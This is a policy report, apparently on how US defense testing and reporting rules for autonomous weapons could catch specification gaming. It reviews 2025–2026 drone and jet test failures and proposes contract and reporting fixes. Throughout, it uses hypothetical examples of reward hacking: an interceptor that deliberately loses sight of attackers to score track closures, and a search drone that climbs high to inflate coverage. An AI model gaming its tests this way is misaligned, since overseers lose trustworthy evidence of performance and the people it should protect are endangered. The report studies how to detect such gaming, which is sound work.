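It makes sense to ask for all three. If only 20 of 1,000 photographs contain a truck, software that always answers "no truck" is 98 percent accurate, but its recall is zero.

Recall can mislead too, because somebody has to decide which targets are in the dataset. Suppose there are 50 trucks in the valley, and the high-flying drone happens to pass close enough to four of them for a person labeling its photographs to recognize them. The software detects all four. If the labels define the real targets, its recall is

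4 ÷ 4 = 100 percent.

If the testers parked the trucks themselves and count all 50, it is

4 ÷ 50 = 8 percent.

The first calculation fits the manual's definition, which refers to positive samples "in the dataset." It also resembles the one the Army's evaluators relied on for the Aquila drone.

Another requirement in the manual would help more, because it makes testers consider both how often a system correctly performs its assigned tasks and "how often the system performed unintended tasks." They need to understand in detail what the system is supposed to do and how. A tester who took this seriously would ask whether the interceptor's assigned tasks included losing sight of an attacker. But the requirement is one item in a long list about how people and machines work together, and the manual sets no limit on the number of unintended tasks.

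One suggested practice could even encourage gaming. The manual allows developers to repeat the training until the software reaches its required scores. This is sensible if the scores measure the right thing. But as the manual itself points out, training the same software twice on the same data can produce different results. Suppose each training run has a 10 percent chance of stumbling on a loophole. Over ten runs, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

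1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent.

If honest versions keep missing the required score, the first version to reach it may well be one that found the loophole.

### Access to the company's data and software

The program manager must ensure that testers can see the training data, the information describing those data, and the technical specifications of the AI models. The company's datasets, its trained models and the associated data rights must also be available to the joint test team. Before the government signs a contract, the test organizations should work with the program manager on terms that give them access to:

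- the company's development network and computers
- its training and validation data
- its models, including their structure and trained parameters
- its training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the company's own results
- its safety documents and software emulators

A tester with everything on this list could rerun the company's tests and perhaps retrain the software from scratch. The manual never mentions rewards, presumably because it excludes reinforcement learning, which uses them, but "training methods" could reasonably include the formula for calculating the interceptor's rewards.

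The manual applies only to parts of the Defense Department, so it can require a program manager to obtain the training data but can't require the company to hand them over. That requirement has to be in the contract. If the contract covers only a summary of each test, the manager must still provide material that the company isn't obliged to sell. Testers are supposed to "inform" the contract, but this gives them no power to stop the program office from signing a bad one. The operational test office has more leverage over programs on its oversight list because it can reject their test plans. It can also approve exceptions to the manual for those programs.

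The Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data, has found that proprietary concerns have made otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers. A weapon can make its decisions with a few hundred written rules that any programmer could follow, but if the company treats those rules as a trade secret, testers see only the weapon's inputs and outputs. A contract could solve that problem, whereas it may take years of research to explain why a large neural network made a particular decision, which even the engineers who trained it may be unable to do.

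Like the department's general instruction, the manual encourages testers to use contractor results, but for AI it also requires test plans to describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, for example by stating where the data came from and which conditions they include. An evaluator who knows that a company tested its truck recognizer on photographs from the same summer flights it trained on can give that test less weight.

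Some of the most useful checks are optional. The manual uses "must" for the data management plan and for tests of the complete weapon, but "may" for tests of the AI model alone. These optional tests include examining how the software learns and tracking its performance during training. Tracking could show when gaming began, but a test agency could follow the manual without doing it.

### Writing down unexpected behavior

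The manual defines emergent behavior as unexpected, unprogrammed patterns, actions or behaviors that arise when simple components interact in a complex AI system. The joint test team must document "unexpected or emergent behavior" in the system under test, and the test organizations must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. When the complete weapon is tested, any emergent behavior must also be described as the system learns and changes.

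This requirement is the closest the manual comes to a duty to record gaming. It applies even without a failure or a low score. A soldier who noticed that the search drone always climbed to its maximum height could have the test team write it down, even if the scoring criteria counted every flight as a success.

But the manual covers operational and live-fire tests, so a company engineer who sees the drone climbing in the simulator has no duty under it to tell anyone, and the operational test might be two years away. The manual also sets no deadline, severity ranking or special form for these records. Testers report results under the department's general rules, so a line about odd flight paths could end up in an appendix.

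Whether a behavior counts as "unexpected" also depends on what the testers expected. If the company says in its briefing that the drone "prefers a high-altitude search pattern," testers might see it climb and not record it. An independent description of how the drone should search, written before the test, would make the trick much easier to recognize.

The manual deals fairly well with software that changes after a test. Test plans must explain when and how often the company retrains its models, including during the test, and which tests to repeat afterward. Programs must monitor a weapon for changes that call for new tests. Test organizations must support monitoring in service, including ways to go back to an earlier version if problems appear. The Army might therefore discover that the interceptor is turning away from its targets even if earlier tests missed it. But somebody has to review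 these plans and records, and the operational test office has lost much of its staff since the manual came out.

### The 2025 guidebooks

Developmental testing comes earlier and is closer to the company's own work, but the Department of Defense's documents on how to do it for AI are mostly advice. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which is about 190 pages long, is primarily for independent government test teams and is also meant to inform industry. It leaves out organizational roles and responsibilities because "this guidebook is not a directive."

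The department's advice is in one way broader in scope than its binding manual. It covers autonomous systems that act physically in the world and use AI, whether that AI comes from machine learning or complex programmed rules, and it doesn't list reinforcement learning among its exclusions. It also covers a system's whole life, from early simulations and contractor testing to use in the field. It therefore extends to the search drone's training, which the manual doesn't cover.

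The first problem the guidebook lists in testing autonomous systems is that the requirements for their behavior are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test. The search drone shows how this leads to gaming. "Photograph at least 95 percent of the search area" is easy to test but too narrow. "Find the enemy" is closer to what the Army wants, but nobody can score it without deciding how many vehicles, how quickly and how many false alarms are acceptable. A program office in a hurry will probably choose the easier one to score.

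The guidebook's list of problems also includes whether data are available, realistic, secure and sufficient. It also lists black-box components, which are parts whose inner workings testers can't examine. The guidebook warns that these parts lead to unknown performance in untested situations. For the interceptor, one such situation might be an attacker approaching low over water.

Several of the guidebook's methods could help expose gaming. One is cognitive instrumentation, which means equipping a system to record how it reaches its decisions. The recording might show that an interceptor still had a clear view of an attacker when it turned away, which would be strong evidence against a faulty sensor. The guidebook also recommends adversarial testing, failure path testing and automated searches for outliers. A search for outliers could find flights in which a track closed unusually early,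 if someone had included that measurement. It would not help if every flight showed the same trick, because none would stand out.

An earlier guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), covers AI more generally. It lists emergent behavior among the areas where developmental testing will be "critical to avoid costly rework." A program manager who agrees can require the company to look for such behavior and report it, but one who is short of money can decide that the advice doesn't apply to their program.

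### Directive 3000.09

The department has a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). When the department updated the directive in January 2023, it said the purpose was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as an attack on the wrong people.

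The directive requires verification, validation and realistic testing. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the tests should help show that weapons "function as expected and intended," operate within geographic limits, allow people to stop them, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

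Working "as intended" is a better standard than a coverage score. The interceptor fails that standard regardless of its score. But the officials who apply the standard depend on the evidence they receive, and a high score would look like good evidence that the interceptor works as intended.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This could apply to a weapon that a company has retrained, but someone has to judge whether the new software is different enough. A retrained interceptor might behave very differently even if its listed missions and targets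 stay the same.

The directive wouldn't cover the search drone, which carries no weapon, even if soldiers relied on its reports when choosing targets. It also exempts from review some defensive weapons that a person supervises, and the interceptor might be one of them. Laboratory work doesn't need the review either, although that is when the interceptor would learn its trick.

The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need," Breaking Defense reported. In 2019 a department spokesperson told the same outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This could mean that no weapon had met the conditions for review or that the department had granted waivers. According to DefenseScoop, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

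### The 2026 rewrite

The directive's requirements may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the deeper problem was disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. The definition matters for testing because it determines which weapons need the senior review.

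Annual reviews make sense because AI changes much faster than the policy, which the department had last updated in 2023. But in a June 12 letter to Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that hasty changes could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an incident to turn a host country against American bases. He asked what would reduce the risks if a new version of the policy shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force, and he requested answers by June 26.

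Congress was considering its own rules at the same time. The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's version was more specific than the House version, which left more to the Pentagon. Neither was law when the article was written, and the association considered the Senate rules' prospects uncertain.

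### What Congress must be told

*Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*, section 130g of title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the 2026 rewrite can't remove it.

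The department must also tell Congress when it changes the directive and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Every year through 2029, it must send the defense committees a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the fiscal 2026 act added legal reviews to that report.

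These waiver notices would usefully alert lawmakers that the department had skipped a safeguard. But a notice can arrive after troops have the weapon, and it doesn't have to include test results. If a new directive dropped a review, the department would no longer need to waive it, and Congress would get one explanation of the change instead of a notice about each weapon.

The interceptor probably wouldn't lead to a waiver notice under either version. If it is exempt from the review, there is nothing to waive, and if it isn't, the program office can take it through the review as usual, with a test score five points above the Army's requirement.

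## How recent failures of autonomous systems in testing became public

The public learned about most of the recent test failures of autonomous systems from reporters, who relied on leaked documents, videos and insiders. Many of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve Anduril Industries, a defense company that makes drones, interceptors and Lattice, software that directs many uncrewed machines at once. According to *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), most contractors bid on government projects and get paid in advance, but Anduril promised to develop its technology first and then sell it. Some of its early testing therefore probably happens before any program office is involved.

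### Three accidents with drone boats

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. More than a dozen idled because they didn't follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, a summary of the press reports. The idle boats could have endangered other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

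In a routine Navy follow-up report, four sailors complained of security and safety violations and of "misguidances" by Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. Shelby Holliday and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal saw the report and wrote about it on November 27, 2025, six months after the exercise. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts their article. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely.

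Idling may well be the right response for a boat that can't accept an order, since it is safer than continuing at speed. The sailors' complaint about the company's advice is more serious, but the excerpt doesn't describe that advice.

Two more accidents happened that summer during separate Navy tests. David Jeans of Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled off the California coast the month before. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which nobody had reported until then.

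A few weeks before the collision, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. The support boat's captain went into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention. The trade news site DefenseScoop first reported this accident.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind its product's safety. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

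The Navy had been more forthcoming in April, when its drone boat office announced a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats. It called the demonstration "a major step forward" on LinkedIn.

### Crashes, a nail and a fire

The Altius is a winged Anduril drone that can conduct surveillance or carry munitions. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and it dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to earth in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* revealed both crashes later that month, citing an Air Force test summary. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place but declined to say more. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced it would buy up to $50 million more of the drones.

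The Wall Street Journal also reported two Anduril failures from August 2025, about three months after they happened. In one, the engine of the Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet, was damaged before a planned Air Force test flight in California. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* mentions a nail found after a ground run. Anduril announced the jet's first flight on October 31 (Cushman, 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*), so the Fury was already flying when the public heard about the damaged engine.

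The other failure involved the Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones. It crashed during a test in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. (Sherwood News' *WSJ* put the fire in California.)

An earlier crash became public much faster. In January 2025, during an Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, Anduril's small Ghost X helicopter spun out of control and came down near soldiers. A video appeared that month on an Instagram account run by an Army veteran. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

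### Anduril's answer

Anduril doesn't deny the failures. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes at length from an essay in which the company wrote "we do fail … a lot" and described failure as part of its method. More than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year. They push equipment until something breaks, fix it and test it again. Anduril considers large exercises the right place for problems to surface because they connect systems built on different assumptions. The company said that before testing resumed, it had fixed the software fault that stopped the drone boats.

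Anduril can also point to improvements. Its first Ghost drones struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, so its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units to redesign them. The new version, Ghost X, met new performance standards in the U.S. government's electronic warfare tests, and thirteen Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. When routine checks showed that a software fault was making an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, the company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later. If engineers had waited for a perfect design, they would probably have discovered these problems later, and soldiers would have had nothing to use in the meantime.

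Hart argues in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that testing to failure helped the United States develop weapons faster than the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and that it is better to have an explosion on a test range than on a battlefield. Hart has an interest in the argument, having co-written a book with the technology chief of Palantir, another new defense company, where Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, used to work. But the point about test ranges is hard to dispute, and engineers learn very little from a test that was unlikely to fail.

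Schimpf told Albergotti that established contractors were trying to "knock us down a peg." Luckey objected to the attention paid to the fire, which he said had covered 0.0002 percent of the test site (TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ ‘We Fail a Lot’ hit piece* (2025)). Taken literally, that percentage implies a site of

22 acres ÷ 0.000002 = 11 million acres,

or more than a sixth of Oregon, so it may refer to the airspace or simply be wrong. His other comparison is more persuasive. Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base, has more than 200 fires a year, and the weapons there are mature.

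These cases don't establish that Anduril's products fail more often than other companies' products, and Anduril's own figures don't establish that failures are rare. The company told Reuters that the reported failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, but it also says that it fails a lot. If both statements are true, many failures never became public. Anduril said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't provide the results, and Reuters couldn't determine how many flights had failed.

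The trial-and-error argument is also stronger for a prototype than for a product already in use. Anduril had sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023 and described the drone as battle-ready. A new version or a harder test could explain the Florida crashes, but the company's account of the launcher doesn't. A high rate of testing also doesn't address the four sailors' complaint, which was about what the company had told them.

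Anduril has sometimes disclosed failures without being asked. In November 2025, two days after Luckey asked his followers on X whether the company should share more "behind the scenes," it posted a video of its new Omen drone crash-landing. But when a rocket motor exploded at its Mississippi factory in June 2026, the company confirmed the explosion only after WIRED asked, according to The Next Web (2026). An executive then posted photos of the charred equipment.

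### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The Fury is one of two jets in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, in which the Air Force is developing semi-autonomous drones to fly alongside fighters and take direction from their pilots. General Atomics makes the other, the YFQ-42A. The companies ran much of the early testing themselves. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reported that Anduril tested several Furies on the ground at its own facility before the first flight. Anduril planned for the aircraft to take off and land by itself while people supervised. General Atomics used a remote pilot for its jet's first flight, in August 2025, to collect better data and reduce risk.

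The Air Force later became more directly involved. A Fury flew from Anduril's test site in Southern California to Edwards Air Force Base, where the company handed it to the Experimental Operations Unit, according to Janes. In April 2026, airmen from the unit, who were not engineers or test pilots, flew the jet on several sorties.

That same week, on April 6, one of the program's YFQ-42As crashed after taking off from General Atomics' own airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. The Washington Times (2026) credits Breaking Defense with the first report. General Atomics published its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) the same day, announcing a pause in flight testing and an investigation. The Air Force told Defense One that it would follow its standard mishap procedures (*General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash*, 2026).

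The company's statement said its jets flew regularly at company facilities "as part of their operational test and evaluation program," a phrase that normally refers to government-run tests with typical users. The version on the company's website describes the aircraft as being in a "technical maturation and risk reduction phase," but the version quoted in *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap* (Wolfe, 2026) describes it as being in "low-rate initial production." General Atomics may have corrected a mistake, but the difference matters under the law on operational testing, and an outsider would have trouble knowing which description was right.

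The company and the Air Force investigated together, and flights resumed on May 20, after 44 days. The next day, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gave the cause as "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft." The company had changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" had endorsed the change. In June, its president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for this jet.

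The autopilot handles the basics of flying. Separate software from other companies, the "AI pilot," chooses maneuvers based on a person's general directions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, 2026). The crash is therefore almost no evidence of how well the AI pilot makes decisions.

This public explanation was quicker and clearer than in any of the other serious cases, but it doesn't cover how the autopilot got the weight wrong, whether earlier flights had shown signs of the problem, or why simulation hadn't caught it. The Air Force sometimes publishes much more. It released an accident report on the death of a contract employee during a 2023 ground test of an MQ-9A drone, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *MQ-9A Accident Report Released*. It also published a report on another MQ-9A, worth $23.6 million,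 that crashed overseas in August 2025 without hurting anyone. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) is dated August 13, 2026, almost a year after that crash.

The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a similar report on the YFQ-42A. If it takes as long as it did for the overseas crash, a report would come out in March 2027. It may never publish one, especially if General Atomics still owned the aircraft. Either way, the safety privilege would protect some of the investigators' findings from release.

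The Air Force gave both companies production contracts in June 2026, within weeks of the YFQ-42A's return to flight, and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said the response to the crash showed the Air Force was right to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. That principle is sound if the tests are hard enough to find the faults, but Wolfe points out that a crash can stall testing when a company has only a few expensive prototypes. Helfrich replied, in effect, that the Air Force had a second company's jet to fly.

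Announcements of successes have also included few details. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that the Fury fired a missile in July and the YFQ-42A fired one in November, both at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. These shots can show that a jet releases a missile properly, but digital targets leave no wreckage for outsiders to examine. Both jets are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. The Air Force has promised only "limited details" afterward and won't discuss the test plans or the outcomes it wants.

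### Who recorded each failure, and how long it took

The table lists the earliest record that the press or a company has described. In most cases, the machines and the people running the test must have produced earlier ones.

| Failure | Who ran the test, and where | Earliest record described in public | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Army exercise, Germany | Video, author unknown | Instagram post | Weeks at most |
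| Lattice boats idle, May 2025 | Navy exercise at sea | Navy follow-up report | Wall Street Journal | 6 months |
| BlackSea tow accident, mid-2025 | Navy test | None | DefenseScoop | Weeks |
| Saronic and BlackSea collision, July 2025 | Navy test off California | Videos, author unknown | Reuters | About a month |
| Fury engine damage, August 2025 | Ground run in California, probably by Anduril | None | Wall Street Journal | 3 months |
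| Anvil crash and fire, August 2025 | Oregon test site, probably Anduril | None | Wall Street Journal | 3 months |
| Two Altius crashes, November 2025 | Air Force, at least one at Eglin in Florida | Air Force test summary | Reuters | Weeks |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | General Atomics, at its own airport | Company statement | Breaking Defense and the company | Same day |

Government employees wrote the only two internal documents in the table, the Navy report and the Air Force test summary, and both came from tests that the military ran. No company's internal failure report has become public in any of these cases. This could be because company engineers are less willing to leak, or because reporters have fewer sources at company sites. Either way, a failure that only a company's employees see seems less likely to become public, unless it is as serious as the loss of a jet.

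### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, by contrast, buys cheap attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets, in which the government runs the trials and military operators evaluate the drones. The first took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, and the second at Fort Carson, Colorado, a few months later. The Defense Innovation Unit, which declined to comment on the L3Harris contract, runs the program.

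Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that operators in the second Gauntlet flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. The program's website ranks the top five in each of two contests, deep strike and close-quarters battle, and names the entrants that missed the rankings, six in the first contest and seven in the second. The ranked and unranked entrants add up to 23, so none was left out because of a poor result. Anduril's critics and defenders have no comparable list of its tests.

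The published results contain much less about how drones failed. Officials said that only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometers, in a post celebrating the second Gauntlet, where each of the 11 types tested at long distance reached 15. The improvement is probably real, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. A type could fairly be said to have reached 15 kilometers even if only one of its twenty attempts got that far. Harper's account gives no crash counts or causes for individual drones, so a reader can't tell whether a low-placed drone lost its radio link, hit a tree or missed the target.

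Even so, the trials give the government the most important records from the start, so it doesn't have to ask a company how many sorties there were. The department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers, but a ranking can still reward the wrong thing. Companies have roughly six months between Gauntlets to tune their drones to whatever earned points in the last one.

### Faults, errors and gaming

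| Type of problem | Cases | Who gave the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Ghost X rotor, Fury engine | Anduril for the rotor, press reports for the engine |
| Software | Lattice boats, YFQ-42A autopilot | Anduril for the boats, General Atomics after a joint review for the jet |
| Software and human error | BlackSea tow accident, Saronic and BlackSea collision | One anonymous person |
| Not made public | Both Altius crashes, Anvil crash | Nobody |

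The labels for the causes of these failures are not firm. If the Fury's engine sucked in a nail, the damage was mechanical, but somebody probably left the nail there. Anduril attributed the stopped boats to a software fault, while the sailors also blamed the company's guidance. The companies supplied most of the explanations, and only the explanation for the YFQ-42A followed a review that the government is known to have shared.

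None of these cases shows specification gaming. The boats, drones and jets all visibly failed to do what their operators wanted, and there is no sign that any of them was earning a good score at the time. This is only weak evidence that gaming is rare, because the press tends to cover accidents that people can see, such as a collision or a 22-acre fire. The search drone's failure would be harder to notice because it would produce smooth footage of a valley.

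Coverage also depends on which company is involved. Anduril was worth more than $30 billion when the stories appeared, and it said the stories were "clearly sourced" from its competitors. If that is true, an obscure company with no worried rivals could have just as many failures without the press reporting them.

Public incident databases don't correct for this if they draw on the same articles. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* is a single entry built from more than two dozen news stories, many of which repeat the Reuters and Wall Street Journal reports. Its automatic labels are also inconsistent. They classify one copy of the Reuters story as an "incident" (actual harm) and another as a "hazard" (only potential harm).

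Leaks have the same weakness when the leaked record relies on a bad measure. The Altius crashes became public because a test summary recorded them as crashes, but a reporter who obtained the search drone's test summary would find a coverage score close to 100 percent.

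## Ways to make contractors report gaming behavior

A weapons company can obey every current reporting rule without telling the government that its software is gaming a test. Congress, GAO and outside researchers have proposed changes that could help, although most of them address other problems. The closest working example is a federal order that makes companies report crashes of driverless cars.

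### What driverless car companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued its Standing General Order on automated vehicle crash reporting in 2021. NHTSA said that before then, timely crash notices were limited and varied by manufacturer. The original order went to 108 companies and required them to report some crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

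NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect in June 2025 and extended the shortest deadline to five days. It applies to crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The rules are stricter for automated driving, in which the car can do all the driving at least some of the time, than for driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road:

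| Result of the crash | Which systems | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Both | Five days after the company hears of it |
| A vehicle needs towing | Automated driving only | Five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Automated driving only | The 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | Automated driving only, in some cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved | The 15th of the next month |

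The order covers prototypes, which many defense clauses don't cover if the company still owns them. The deadline starts when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company that doesn't report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

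On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company gave NHTSA the video the same day. A report ten days after the crash didn't correct the omission, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

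In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). In November, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks it. The fines probably hurt Cruise less than losing its California license, which the state revoked after the crash.

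The omission was easy to prove because the form required a description of what happened after the impact, and NHTSA had the video. If a weapons company summarizes a test in one paragraph and keeps the logs to itself, the government has nothing to compare the summary with.

A similar order for weapons, extended to company test sites, would have covered several of the accidents that reporters uncovered in 2025, but it would miss almost all gaming. The base-defense interceptor in the earlier example deliberately lost sight of 700 attackers without crashing, so its maker would have had nothing to report. NHTSA can investigate problems that haven't caused a crash, but its order doesn't require companies to report them.

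### A definition that includes passing the wrong way

A rule could instead require companies to report any case in which a system met a test's success criterion, or raised its score, without accomplishing the task's purpose, even if nothing broke and the system passed. This would close a gap in the existing clauses, which let a company argue that gaming is neither a safety problem nor a departure from the contract.

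Someone would have to write down the system's purpose before the test. For the interceptor, "stop attackers from reaching the base" would be enough. The program office, the testers and a few soldiers could agree on that in an afternoon. It would take more work to measure, separately from the score, whether the interceptor achieved that purpose, for example with a range radar.

Companies could fairly object that "without accomplishing the purpose" is vague. Software tries thousands of odd things during training, and the government would not want a report on each one. The rule could cover only gaming that affected a result the company gave the government, or that remained in a version it submitted for testing. It could also require one report per kind of behavior instead of one per test run. The interceptor's maker would then file one report about the turning trick, noting that it happened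 700 times.

The House has considered a definition that comes close. House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in subcommittee text from May 2026, defines an AI incident as an event in which a system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
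- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in the real world or in a realistic environment
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The search drone that photographs valleys hasn't hurt anyone, and it stays below its maximum height. Its behavior would probably meet the third test in the soldiers' trial but not in the company's simulator, unless the simulator counts as realistic. The fourth test fits best, because a truck the drone misses could carry troops who attack. The behavior might also count as an AI "vulnerability" under the bill, which includes systemic issues that could materially affect performance.

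A careful lawyer could therefore read the House's definition to include gaming, but an engineer looking at a score of 99 percent might never think to read it that way. Adding "or passes a test by unintended means" would make clear that gaming is covered and has no downside.

### Logs, reward formulas and discarded versions

A duty to report gaming helps only if somebody finds it. Contracts could require the company to deliver the records that would let government testers look for themselves:

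| Record | What it would show about the interceptor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definition | The software earns a point whenever a track closes | The company may consider it a trade secret |
| Simulator logs | 700 tracks closed while the attacker was still flying | Somebody has to search them |
| Discarded versions and their scores | The score jumped while interceptions barely rose | Training may produce too many versions to keep |

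Storage is cheap. If the log of one simulated mission takes up 50 megabytes, 40,000 missions need

40,000 × 50 MB = 2 terabytes,

which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training can involve millions of missions, so the contract could ask for a sample of those and a complete set from the final tests. It could ask for discarded versions at regular intervals, plus any version the company dropped because it was cheating. Analysts' time would cost more than the storage, and the company would charge for preparing the files. The price is likely to be lower if the government asks before signing the contract, while other companies are still competing for it.

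*Safe and Effective*, published in March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommended contract language that makes companies share information about their design techniques and engineering practices, including which parts of a system use AI. One aim was to avoid "hidden AI" that testers don't know is there. Such language would tell testers that the interceptor learned by trial and error, so they would know to ask what it was rewarded for. The contract would still have to name the reward definition and the logs.

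CNAS also wanted testers and operators to keep revising performance measures with the program office, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field. That advice addresses the cause of gaming more directly than any reporting rule. Nine months later, GAO recommended similar involvement by testers and users.

The department's AI testing manual and guidebooks already encourage some of what CNAS proposed, but what a company must deliver still depends on its contract. The assessment framework that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires should add a little, because it must cover development documents and testing procedures. However, the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The act's definition of a major system excludes anything with fewer than 500 users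 a year in the department and anything used only for research, development or testing, so it leaves out a drone still in its maker's simulator.

Trade secrets are the most serious obstacle. A company may have spent years working out how to reward its software, and a competitor could learn a lot from a single page. Government testers should still see that page, but the contract could limit access to a few named analysts and bar them from working for competitors.

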